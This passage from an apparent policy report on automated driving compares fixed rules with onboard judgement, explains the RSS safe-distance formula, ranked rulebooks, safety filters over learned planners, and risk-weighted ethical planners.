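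Tsipursky wants those standards to cover exceptional situations. Manufacturers would have to identify conditions in which ordinary driving rules may conflict with emergency directions, temporary road layouts or the safety of people outside the vehicle, then demonstrate what the vehicle does in each, including when its confidence drops. The rules should specify when the vehicle may act alone, when it must slow or stop, and who may override it. A plain-language "safety contract" would describe what everyone else should expect.

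A rule that vehicles slow down when they detect something strange largely answers the objection that rules can't foresee everything, because it doesn't require a specific instruction for each strange event. Such events are difficult to detect, though, and Uber's software failed to do so in Tempe. A standard would have to test whether the vehicle can detect when it has reached its limits in scenes its engineers haven't prepared it for.

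Tsipursky also thinks regulators don't need access to every line of software. That seems right for most purposes, but a demonstration at a roadblock wouldn't reveal a setting such as Uber's one-second wait, because nothing at a roadblock requires sudden braking.

### How to sort the choices

A computer can weigh options in half a second, even though a person can't, so the vehicle rarely lacks time to calculate. Many people overlook this when they assume that an emergency calls for a fixed rule when time is short. The vehicle does lack time to look again or for anyone to help, so it should rely only on facts it can perceive at once. With more time, it can slow down first, and if it can stop safely, it can leave the choice to a person.

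Whether to use a fixed rule or onboard judgement depends on how often a situation comes up and how much the cases vary. A fixed rule suits frequent, similar cases, as Kaplow's argument implies. If the cases are frequent but varied, onboard judgement is more suitable, because engineers have plenty of data but would struggle to write a rule. Engineers should still write a rule for a rare event they can describe precisely, such as a tyre bursting. For rare events that nobody can describe in advance, the default is still to slow down.

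Policy writers should also list what the vehicle must establish before using each option. To brake, it must detect something solid in its path. To swerve, it must also establish that the space beside it is empty and will stay empty, and that the tyres will grip. An option that depends on five facts is less reliable than one that depends on one. If the vehicle gets each fact right 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all five right only about 95 percent of the time.

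Policies can leave reversible actions to the vehicle more freely. A vehicle that slows for a plastic bag can speed up again, but it can't undo swerving into a cyclist or moving off with somebody underneath, which a Cruise robotaxi did in San Francisco in 2023. Stopping isn't always reversible either. The Czech news report *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře* (Centrum.cz) describes how an empty Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas, blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting on March 1, 2026, forcing it to take another route.

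The decision also depends on whether people nearby have to predict what the vehicle will do. A fire crew unrolling a hose needs to know that a stopped car won't set off again. But nobody else needs to know how a vehicle chooses its exact speed on an empty road.

Finally, a choice that ranks people should never be left to the vehicle. Better sensors would not change this, because knowing people's ages more accurately would not make it fair to rank people by age. The vehicle may still use age to predict behaviour. Children run into the road more often than adults, and slowing down for them doesn't mean that their lives are worth more. Engineers can keep the two uses apart by supplying the age estimate to the software that predicts movements but not to the software that scores harm.

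These considerations will sometimes conflict. Swerving happens in varied circumstances, which favours judgement, but it is irreversible and needs reliable perception, which favours a rule. Reliability of perception should usually matter most, because a vehicle that misperceives the scene can't benefit from the freedom to choose.

### A rule and judgement compared

An illustrative comparison shows why. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 emergencies of the same general kind. A fixed rule, such as braking hard and staying in the lane, is wrong in 3 percent of them. Onboard judgement is wrong in only 1 percent when the vehicle perceives the scene correctly, but it needs more information than the rule, and misperception adds another 3 percent:

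failures of the rule = 1,000 × 3% = 30

failures of judgement = 1,000 × (1% + 3%) = 40

Judgement therefore does worse than the rule overall, although it is much better at deciding what to do. The two do equally well when misperception adds 2 percent. If better sensors reduce misperception below that level, judgement does better, so a sound decision in favour of the rule may need to change after a few years.

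Counting failures treats them as equally bad. Multiplying each count by the average harm per failure allows for differences. For example, the rule might fail by hitting something that a swerve would have missed, while judgement might fail by swerving into people who were in no danger. If judgement's failures are twice as harmful on average, and the less harmful kind of failure counts as 1, the totals are 30 for the rule and 80 for judgement. Misperception would have to fall to 0.5 percent for judgement to be as good as the rule. If the rule's failures are twice as harmful instead, the totals are 60 for the rule and 40 for judgement, and judgement stays ahead until misperception exceeds 5 percent.

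Adding an exception can help when many of the rule's failures happen in the same situation. Suppose 15 of its 30 failures happen when a stationary vehicle blocks the lane and the next lane is clear. The company could add an exception for that case. If the exception prevents all 15 failures but the vehicle wrongly applies it five times, the total falls to 20, which is fewer than with the plain rule or judgement. This is the main advantage of a default with exceptions, but it works only while the list of exceptions is short enough to test.

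The difference between 30 and 40 is also too small to trust after one trial. If a company tried each approach on a separate set of 1,000 emergencies, the worse approach would look better by chance about one time in ten.

### Eight choices

The table applies these considerations to eight choices. A policy writer might reasonably start with its answers, but a company with unusually good sensors or unusually simple roads could justify different answers for some choices.

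| Choice | Suggested approach | Main reason | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a person in the path | Fixed rule | It comes up often, leaves little time and requires few facts | Only over how much evidence should trigger full braking |
| Slowing beside parked cars | Onboard judgement below a fixed maximum speed | Streets vary widely, and the vehicle can speed up again | Yes, over how much delay is acceptable |
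| Swerving out of the lane | Default of staying in the lane, with an exception if the space is clearly empty | A swerve is irreversible, and other people may not expect it | Yes |
| Crossing a solid line | Default of not crossing, with listed exceptions | Other drivers rely on the line, but obeying it can sometimes cause a crash | Yes |
| Moving after a collision | Default of staying still, with exceptions for dangers such as fire | Somebody may be under the vehicle, where its sensors may not reach | Over the exceptions |
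| Choosing where to stop after a fault | Fixed duty to stop, with onboard judgement about the place | Nobody can list every safe place in advance | Little |
| Obeying a police officer | Default of obeying, with an exception if this would endanger someone | The officer has authority and often knows more than the vehicle does | Yes, over unclear signals |
| Ranking victims | Fixed ban on using personal features | The choice needs public justification, which better sensors can't supply | Little over features, but strongly over numbers |

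A fleet that never swerved would hit some people it could have avoided without endangering anyone, and the German ordinance requires an evasive manoeuvre in such cases. Engineers still have to decide how certain the vehicle must be that the space it would swerve into is empty, so the dispute about swerving is partly about evidence. Comparing the rule with judgement suggests that the vehicle should need to be very certain, because a mistaken swerve can injure someone who would otherwise have been safe.

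Crossing a solid line to avoid a collision and crossing one to get around an obstacle are separate choices, because the vehicle has less time to make the first. If a cyclist has just fallen in its path, the vehicle has to decide within a second or two, and an exception for avoiding a collision is easy to defend if the other lane is empty. If a fallen tree blocks the road, the vehicle can stop and ask a technical supervisor, as German law requires. Letting the vehicle decide would save time, and may be reasonable on a straight, empty road if its sensors have enough range. On a bend, the vehicle should wait for the supervisor.

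The difficulty with obeying a police officer is recognising the instruction. The vehicle has to distinguish the officer from a bystander in a bright jacket, and an order to stop from a wave to someone else. Centrum.cz reports that NHTSA documented 22 reports of unexpected behaviour by Waymo vehicles in a preliminary investigation, including failures to follow people directing traffic. California has partly avoided the problem by relying on messages as well as gestures. The same report says that, under rules that took effect there in July 2026, manufacturers must respond to emergency services within 30 seconds and their vehicles must leave a closed area within two minutes. Those times are fast enough for a road closure but too slow to help an officer in the path of an oncoming lorry.

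The dispute over whether the number of victims should count is the hardest to keep out of the software. Suppose one path puts three people at a 20 percent risk of death each, and another puts one person at a 40 percent risk. A planner that adds up the risks scores the paths at 0.6 and 0.4 expected deaths and drives towards the single person, while one that minimizes the highest risk to any individual drives towards the three. An engineer could pick either formula without discussing the question, and any formula that adds up harm, including Goodall's, counts victims automatically. German law leaves the question open, so the company should decide it explicitly before anyone writes the formula.

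## Writing fixed rules that a vehicle can apply at once

Drivers learn to keep a safe distance from the car in front. To turn that advice into metres for an ADS, somebody has to decide how hard each car might brake.

### From "keep a safe distance" to a formula

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out fixed rules of this kind for the driving-technology company Mobileye. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), interprets the legal duty to take reasonable care when doing something that could harm others, and turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. Drivers should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on their right of way. They should be careful where they can't see far, and they must avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another.

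For the first rule, the model considers the worst case that a driver could reasonably expect. The front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes a moment to respond, may even be speeding up during that time, and then brakes less hard than the front car. The safe distance *d* is the smallest gap that still prevents a collision:

d = v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)² ÷ (2 × b) − u² ÷ (2 × B)

- *v* is the speed of the rear car, and *u* is the speed of the front car.
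- *t* is the rear car's response time.
- *a* is the most that the rear car might accelerate during the response time.
- *b* is the least that the rear car will brake once it has responded.
- *B* is the most that the front car might brake.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car travels before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The formula subtracts the last term, the front car's braking distance, because the front car keeps moving forward while it slows down. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

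Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds and might accelerate at 3 m/s² until then, and the front car might brake at 8 m/s². The answer then depends on how hard the rear car will brake:

at 4 m/s²: d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 metres

at 6 m/s²: d = 10 + 0.4 + 38.5 − 25 = 23.9 metres

If the gap falls below *d*, the rear car must respond within *t* and then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying this rule never runs into the car ahead. When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car still has just enough room to respond and brake, so it either regains a safe gap or stops in time. The same argument then applies to the next emergency. The proof holds only if the front car brakes no harder than *B* and doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports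 a similar proof for cars following one another, done with a theorem prover, a program that checks each logical step.

### Who should choose the numbers

The two answers differ by 19 metres only because they assume different promises from the company about how hard its own vehicle will brake. At 4 m/s², the vehicle must leave a long gap but can usually brake gently. At 6 m/s², it can leave a shorter gap but has to brake harder in an emergency, and it couldn't keep that promise on ice.

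*B* is an assumption about how hard the car in front can brake. If it is too low, that car can brake harder than the formula allows for. If it is infinite, the vehicle must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and the safe distance in the first calculation rises from 43 to 68 metres. The German ordinance's figure of 10 m/s² would make it 48 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, because a vehicle that always assumes the worst case can't take part in normal traffic.

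The rule for following distance can be written as a table or a formula. For lane-keeping systems at up to 60 km/h, UNECE sets the minimum time gap in a table. At 60 km/h, a car must stay at least 1.6 seconds (26.7 metres) behind the vehicle ahead, and a heavy lorry 2.4 seconds (40 metres). With the figures above, the RSS formula requires a car to keep 33 metres at that speed if it brakes at 4 m/s², and 19 metres if it brakes at 6 m/s². The table is easier to check, but it doesn't account for the speed of the vehicle ahead.

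*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) turns similar advice from Britain's Highway Code into a third formula. It multiplies a basic stopping distance by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, the road and the vehicle. If a wet road doubles the distance and fog increases it by half, this formula doubles the distance, whereas multiplying by both factors would triple it. Both methods are reasonable readings of the Code.

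Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set the values, because those values determine what drivers may assume about each other. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) gives another reason, which is that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

IEEE's Working Group for ADS Behavioral Safety, part of an international engineering association, published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846, in 2022. It sets out, for a number of scenarios, the minimum that developers must assume about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. It doesn't set values for these assumptions, so two companies could both follow it and still keep very different distances from other road users. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) explains how to find and validate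 the values. The standard also doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE states that it doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

It seems best for a public authority to set the assumptions about other people, as Germany has done for braking, and for the manufacturer to supply the figures for its own vehicle's response time and braking. The authority should set those assumptions because everyone on the road bears the risk if the assumptions are wrong. The manufacturer should prove that its vehicle achieves its figures on a wet road with worn tyres.

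### Ranking rules that conflict

A vehicle with many rules sometimes can't obey them all. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the approach taken by the self-driving company nuTonomy, which was to use a *rulebook*, a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule scores how badly a possible outcome violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) points out that such a rule can also express comfort, efficiency or a user's preference.

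The scores have to remain useful after the vehicle has broken a rule. If a speeding rule records only whether the vehicle went over the limit, a vehicle that is already speeding gains nothing by slowing down. Counting the seconds above the limit solves this. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy that the vehicle transfers to human bodies, so that the vehicle still brakes when it can no longer avoid the crash. Uber's software in Tempe lacked a rule of this kind.

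To choose between two paths under a strict ranking, the vehicle compares them on the most important rule and considers the next rule only if they tie. Suppose a person steps into the road too close for the vehicle to stop. The opposite lane is empty, but there is a solid line in between. The vehicle has three paths, with these illustrative scores:

| Path | Rule 1: speed at which it hits the person | Rule 2: how far it falls short of a one-metre gap | Rule 3: distance driven over the solid line |
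|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in the lane | 20 km/h | 1 m | 0 m |
| Brake and steer past within the lane | 0 km/h | 0.7 m | 0 m |
| Brake and cross the line | 0 km/h | 0 m | 15 m |

Rule 1 eliminates braking in the lane. The other two paths tie on that rule, so the vehicle applies rule 2 and crosses the line. It would do so even if it had to stay over the line for 150 metres. If it added up weighted scores instead, a long enough stretch over the line could outweigh hitting the person.

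*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) turns a ranking of rules into a single score for each path. Each rule has a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules below it, so the three rules here have weights of 4, 2 and 1. A path's score is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks, which gives 6, 2 and 1 for the three paths. Breaking a higher rule therefore always adds more to the score than breaking all the lower ones together. But the score ignores how badly a path breaks each rule, so hitting someone at 10 km/h would score the same as hitting them at 50 km/h. This makes it better suited to comparing test results than to choosing how a vehicle should crash.

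### What happens when two rules have no ranking

People might reasonably disagree about whether rule 2 should come before rule 3. If staying in the lane matters more than the one-metre gap, the vehicle steers past within its lane. Censi and colleagues tried both orders on a test car's planner, which had to pass a stationary vehicle. The planner crossed the lane boundary when clearance came first, and stayed in its lane but passed closer when lane keeping came first.

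If nobody ranks the two rules, the rulebook ranks both paths above hitting the person but doesn't choose between them. Censi and colleagues consider this an advantage, since an authority can fix the important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. But the vehicle still has to take one of the paths. If the engineers don't decide which, the choice may depend on something accidental, such as the order in which the software lists its options. A company should therefore list the unranked pairs of rules and record what its planner does with each.

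*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives two reasons why a pair of rules may lack a ranking. The rules may be equally important, in which case engineers can combine them into a weighted sum, provided somebody decides how many metres over the line are worth ten centimetres of clearance. Or they may be incomparable, as in the paper's example of protecting property and protecting animals. A weighted sum of incomparable rules would hide a disagreement that people ought to settle openly.

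Researchers are also looking for evidence about which ranking is right. Chang and colleagues arranged 19 rules in a hierarchy and report that it aligns well with a public dataset of people's preferences among driving paths. However, how a rule is scored can matter as much as its rank. If a clearance rule counts only the closest approach, the vehicle avoids one very near miss but may drive slightly too close for a long time. If the rule adds up every shortfall in clearance, the vehicle may prefer the single near miss.

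Preferences are reasonable evidence about how much room a vehicle should leave, but weaker evidence about whose safety comes first, since people who imagine being passengers answer differently from those who imagine being pedestrians. Similarly, Censi and colleagues would let a vehicle learn its minimum clearance from data but keep safety rules above anything it learns. They want regulators to set the priorities for safety and liability after a public discussion. They estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals, while nuTonomy's own rulebook had about 15.

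One of their experiments shows why liability needs that discussion. They gave the planner false input in which two vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards it. The autonomous vehicle was travelling at 9.5 m/s and couldn't stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, it swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because that path gave it more room to slow down. When the rulebook ranked collisions that would be its own fault as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was going the wrong way.

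The second ranking protects a driver who has done nothing wrong, but it allows a harder impact. A company has a financial interest in avoiding blame, so it shouldn't rank avoiding blame above reducing injury without a public decision. The 2026 UN rules include a duty to reduce the severity of a collision, which suggests the opposite order, at least when both impacts would hurt the same number of people.

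### Why braking in the lane is the default

Crossing the solid line was an easy choice because the opposite lane was certainly empty. In a real emergency, the vehicle may have only a second to check whether that lane is empty, which is one reason to make braking in its own lane the default.

Another reason is that braking distance grows with the square of speed, while the distance needed to swerve grows roughly in proportion to speed. Suppose a car needs 1.5 seconds to move far enough sideways at any speed. At 30 km/h, it travels 12.5 metres in that time, but it could stop in 4.3 metres by braking at 8 m/s². At 100 km/h, it would need 41.7 metres to swerve and 48.2 metres to stop. In this example, swerving takes less distance than braking only above about 86 km/h, so a vehicle in a city would rarely gain much by swerving.

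*Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki, 2020) finds the same pattern when it adds swerving to RSS. At higher speeds, vehicles that can swerve need a shorter following distance than vehicles that only brake, and the paper proves that no collisions occur if everyone keeps this new distance. The proof assumes that the lane or shoulder beside the vehicle is free, and that vehicles don't brake while swerving or return to their old lane once they have committed to the new one. If the new lane turns out to be occupied, such a vehicle would hit whatever is there at close to full speed, whereas a vehicle that brakes too late has at least slowed down before the collision.

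The law also restricts swerving because other people have to predict what the vehicle will do. UNECE requires a lane-keeping system to stay in its lane in a stable way to avoid confusing other road users, and lists the only purposes for which it may deliberately cross a marking:

- to change lanes by the regular procedure
- to avoid a collision in an emergency
- to make way for emergency vehicles
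- to get around an obstacle that partly blocks the lane

To enter another lane, the vehicle needs sensors to the front, side and rear that can assess the danger of doing so. It may enter that lane to pass an obstacle only if it cannot make a regular lane change and does not increase the risk to anyone, and it should aim to limit its extra sideways acceleration to 1.0 m/s². People negotiated these conditions, and in 2022 the open issues before an expert group still included the provisions on crossing a lane marking, according to UNECE's *UN R157* (2022).

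RSS contains a similar restriction. A car must take evasive action if another road user fails to respond properly, but only if it can do so while still meeting its duties towards everyone else. For example, it may not cut in front of a motorcyclist to avoid a car drifting into its lane.

The default may still be too cautious on fast roads. Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026), writing for the European Commission's research centre, note that the models UNECE uses to decide which crashes an ADS should prevent can only brake. Adding an evasive lane change to one model made the standard more demanding, especially when the vehicle was much faster than the one ahead. Regulators who judge a vehicle against a model that can only brake may therefore excuse crashes that a better system would avoid.

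Any swerve needs a space that will stay empty and tyres that will grip. An exception to the default is sound if the following are also true:

- Braking in the lane would not prevent the collision.
- The manoeuvre doesn't force anyone else to brake hard or swerve.
- The vehicle has somewhere safe to go afterwards.

Chang and colleagues describe two real manoeuvres that show the value of the first condition. When a scooter rider fell into the road, a Waymo vehicle swerved into the next lane and avoided a collision. A Tesla made the ride more comfortable for its passengers by entering the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. A rule that allowed a vehicle to leave its lane whenever the next one is clear could permit both.

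### How a safety filter works

Many vehicles now choose their path with a learned planner, a program trained on examples or by trial and error. Engineers can't easily prove that such a planner will obey a rule. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of planners that turn sensor data directly into driving, finds that most published systems offer better test results but no formal guarantee. Engineers can instead place a safety filter, a much simpler program, between the planner and the controls. They then only have to check the filter and don't need to prove anything about the planner.

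*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) divides a filter into a monitor, a fallback and a scheme for intervening. They work together in this order:

1. The planner proposes an action, such as keeping the same speed.
2. The monitor calculates how much margin the vehicle would have left before the situation became unsafe.
3. If the margin is large enough, the filter passes the action on unchanged.
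4. If not, the filter corrects the action or replaces it with the fallback, such as braking in the lane.
5. The vehicle acts, and the cycle starts again a fraction of a second later.

RSS can serve as the monitor. It checks each proposal using the value of *b* that people at the company chose months earlier, however the planner reached that proposal. Suppose both cars from the earlier example are travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres apart, and the planner proposes to keep that speed. If *b* is 6 m/s², the vehicle needs a gap of 24 metres and the monitor accepts the proposal. If *b* is 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 43 metres and the monitor makes it brake.

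Recent tests suggest that such filters help, though none comes close to showing that a vehicle is safe. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) tested a layer that both improves and checks a learned planner's output on 220 simulated routes. Collisions fell from 117 with the planner alone to 97 with the layer. The vehicle also drove further before getting stuck or crashing, so the collision rate fell more steeply, from 8.19 to 5.62 per kilometre, which is still far too high for road use. The best evidence for the checking itself comes from a smaller test on 36 routes, where removing the step that tests whether a path is physically clear raised collisions from 10 to 17 over almost the same distance.

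Computing time doesn't seem to be an obstacle. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) ran a safety filter on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the one ahead. Over 54 runs and 27,000 steps, the controller and filter together took about two milliseconds per step on average. The runs used one computer, and a vehicle's hardware may be slower, but a delay of this size would take up very little of even a one-second time limit.

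A filter can also improve control when a car is already sliding. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a learned planner guided a car through an 18-second drift. Adding a filter reduced the car's average heading error by 41.7 percent and its average sideways error by 26 percent. These figures measure how accurately the car followed its path, so they are weak evidence of how a filter would perform in traffic.

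### How fixed rules fail

A correct formula gives the wrong answer if its inputs are wrong. If the vehicle in the first calculation overestimates the front car's speed by 10 percent, the safe distance it calculates falls from 43 to 38 metres, and it may follow too closely without detecting any problem. In Tempe, a filter that relied on the same perception software as the planner would have made the same mistake about the woman's path.

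One remedy is to calculate with the pessimistic end of each measurement, such as the lowest plausible speed of the front car. Another is to give the filter information from outside the planner's software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend at least two independent systems for detecting any object, so that one can find what the other has missed.

Too much caution can also cause crashes. Suppose a human driver is following the automated vehicle at 20 m/s with a gap of 20 metres, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². The driver needs 55 metres to stop. If the automated vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², it stops after 50 metres, so the driver has 70 metres to stop in. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 25 metres, so the driver has only 45 metres and runs into it. Under RSS the driver would be responsible, but people in both cars could still be hurt.

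The vehicle should therefore brake no harder than the danger requires. De Iaco and colleagues assume comfortable braking in their formula partly to protect the vehicle from tailgaters. UNECE likewise requires that when another car cuts in and shortens the gap, the system restore its following distance at the next opportunity without harsh braking, unless there is an emergency.

Engineers also need to measure how caution affects the vehicle's ability to complete its route. In the test on 36 routes, *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* reports that when the researchers stopped rewarding the vehicle for making progress, collisions fell from 10 to 2, but completed routes also fell from 22 to 15. One possible remedy is to vary how strict the filter is. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* proposes a graded set of filters and uses confidence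 to adjust the strictness. A stricter filter in the set never leaves less margin than a more lenient one.

Rules can also contradict one another, though careful writing prevents some contradictions. In the basic version of RSS, each nearby car limits how much the vehicle may accelerate, and the vehicle can satisfy every limit by obeying the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that adding a single rule can create a conflict. If the vehicle must also speed up when a car approaches fast from behind, it can't obey that rule and stay within the limit set by a car braking in front.

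Even the original rules can conflict at junctions and merges, where routes of different shapes overlap, because staying clear of one car may mean steering towards another. RSS handles many of these cases through right of way. Ranking the rules can settle the others, but only if engineers look for conflicts in advance, for example by testing every pair of rules at simulated junctions.

Finally, there may be no action that complies with every rule. A car surrounded by others on a busy motorway has no action that rules out a crash. A program that searches only for permitted actions would find none and might do nothing. Censi and colleagues avoid this by keeping every outcome available to choose. The vehicle scores the bad options and takes the least bad, so each score has to measure how serious a violation is. A filter's fallback may not prevent a crash either. According to the study of adaptive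 cruise control, its results don't show that emergency braking keeps the vehicle safe, so engineers have to test the fallback as well as the filter.

Sometimes the vehicle creates the problem itself by not planning far enough ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a vehicle that obeys every rule within the stretch of road it is planning for, until it is so close to a traffic sign that it can no longer avoid a violation. The paper proposes predicting further ahead and ranking collision avoidance first, orderly traffic second and efficiency last. The vehicle then has time to slow down without breaking any rule, and if it must break one, it breaks the least important.

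## Setting limits for the choices the vehicle makes itself

Fixed rules and safety filters usually leave a vehicle with several permitted paths. To choose one, its planner needs a way to compare how each path could harm people nearby, and whoever writes that method decides how the vehicle distributes risk.

### Planning by risk

Goodall's score for a path multiplies the probability of each outcome by its severity. A planner that works by risk does this separately for every person nearby, with harm on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the worst harm):

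risk to a person = probability of a collision × expected harm

It then combines these risks into one score for the path. The combining can be done in several ways, and they don't always agree.

Suppose a vehicle carrying one passenger can't stop on an icy street before it reaches a cyclist, and a pedestrian is standing at the opposite kerb. The vehicle can pass close to the cyclist or move towards the middle of the road, where the ice is thicker.

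| | Pass close to the cyclist | Move towards the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 4% × 0.5 = 0.020 | 2% × 0.5 = 0.010 |
| Risk to the pedestrian | 0.5% × 0.6 = 0.003 | 2% × 0.6 = 0.012 |
| Risk to the passenger | 1% × 0.1 = 0.001 | 4% × 0.2 = 0.008 |
| Total risk | 0.024 | 0.030 |
| Highest risk to one person | 0.020 | 0.012 |

A planner that minimises total risk passes close to the cyclist, while one that protects the worst-off person moves towards the middle. Both are working as designed. Over many such encounters, the second planner would cause a quarter more harm than the first but spread it more evenly. With the first, cyclists would bear more than 80 percent of the harm.

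*Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Millan-Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse, 2020) summarises a planner of the second kind, proposed by the philosopher Derek Leben. It borrows John Rawls's idea that people should choose rules without knowing which position they will occupy, in this case passenger, cyclist or pedestrian. For each manoeuvre, the planner finds the lowest chance of survival that anyone involved would have, then picks the manoeuvre where this lowest chance is highest. If manoeuvres are still tied after further comparisons, it chooses between them at random.

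### Combining several principles

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that uses more than one principle. At every time step, it generates many possible paths, sorts them into four levels of validity, scores those at the highest level available and takes the best one. The score normally includes risk, comfort and progress, but if no valid path is left, it includes only risk.

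The planner uses five principles:

- *Overall risk*: keep the average of everyone's risks low.
- *Equality*: keep the differences between people's risks small.
- *Priority for the worst-off*: keep the greatest harm anyone could suffer low, however unlikely it is.
- *Responsibility*: give less weight to the risk of people who helped to create the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.
- *Maximum acceptable risk*: take a path above a set risk only if there is no other option.

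The planner takes a weighted sum of the first three principles and subtracts the discount for responsibility. On the icy street, average risk is slightly lower close to the cyclist (0.008) than in the middle (0.010), but risk is shared much more equally in the middle (an average difference of 0.003, against 0.013 close to the cyclist). The worst-off principle scores both paths the same, because the pedestrian could suffer a harm of 0.6 on either. It doesn't count how likely that harm is, so it is a different test from the last row of the table.

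Equal weights don't give the principles equal influence. A harm of 0.6 is so much larger than an average risk of 0.01 that it would dominate the score. The planner corrects for this by raising the harm to a power that engineers choose. A power of 10, for instance, turns 0.6 into about 0.006. Changing that power could change whom the vehicle protects, even if the weights stay the same.

Responsibility is the most disputable principle. Geisslinger and colleagues want it to discourage people from relying on a vehicle to stop when they step in front of it. But a planner that applied the principle might also have given less weight to the risk to the woman in Tempe, and the researchers concede that it couldn't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

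The paper's printed formula also probably contains an error. It divides the sum of the risks by the number of people but doesn't divide the discount. With three people, a discount of more than a third would make these two terms favour a path that puts the responsible person in more danger, which the paper says the planner must never seek. A reviewer who read only the list of principles would miss this error.

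### What the simulations showed

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways. Some came from recorded traffic, and the researchers designed others to be dangerous. They compared the planner with a "selfish" one that considers only the risk to its own vehicle and a standard one that ignores risk. Since most of the risks were close to zero, they examined the 100 highest for each group of road users.

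The ethical and selfish planners put their own vehicle at similar risk, but the ethical planner put everyone else at less risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists. They still faced more risk than people in vehicles because a collision hurts them more.

Those risks are the software's own estimates. In the simulated crashes, the advantage for pedestrians and cyclists was much less clear, and the ethical and selfish planners did them similar harm. The researchers attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The other road users also followed set paths regardless of what the vehicle did, so the trial had to leave out the responsibility principle. The trial provides good evidence that the weights shift estimated risk in the intended direction, but only weak evidence that fewer people would be hurt.

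The harm estimates also have limits. They are based on American crash records and give the probability of a serious injury from speed, mass, angle and point of impact, with separate models for people inside and outside vehicles. They leave out age, gender and quality of life, but using them can still lead a vehicle to steer towards particular people. When a 1,500-kilogram vehicle hits a stationary car at 10 m/s, the struck car's calculated change in speed is 6 m/s if it weighs 1,000 kilograms, but only 3.75 m/s if it weighs 2,500. An empty vehicle that minimised harm to others would therefore choose to hit the heavier car. Goodall raised the same objection to a vehicle that steers towards people who have paid for protection.

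The probabilities are incomplete too, because they reflect uncertainty only about where others will move, not about whether the software has identified them correctly.

Later research has changed the formula more than it has improved the estimates. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) trains a planner by trial and error, penalising average risk and inequality, and compares this "ethical" mode with a selfish one. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can minimise risk from any road user's point of view, and notes that ethical driving is harder to define and measure than safety or speed.

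Nobody has settled who should choose the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues tested equal weights only as an example, and suggest that countries or even individual users might want different ones. Millan-Blanquel and colleagues would let the user pick one of six ethical theories, within legal limits. They also describe an "ethical knob" that runs from altruistic to egoistic. People outside the vehicle would have to agree to this, as they would to Millar's proposal to let owners choose, and German law already forbids the egoistic end of the scale. Letting users choose seems hard to defend except for comfort and speed on a clear road.

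### Planners that learn from driving

An engineer can at least find the weights in a risk-based planner, but many newer planners have no such weights. An *end-to-end* planner is a neural network that turns sensor data directly into a path. The usual first stage of training adjusts the network until its paths come close to those that drivers took in recorded drives. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), for example, was trained on 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries. Researchers often score such a planner by the average distance between its path and the recorded one, which counts a safer path as an error if the driver didn't take it.

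A company that uses a learned planner may be unable to say what its policy is. Investigators could find the one-second wait in Uber's software, and Uber could remove it. If a learned planner hesitates for a second, the delay comes from a vast set of numbers that nobody chose individually. Engineers can discover the delay by testing, but they can't trace it to anyone's decision, and retraining the network to remove it may change how the vehicle drives in other situations.

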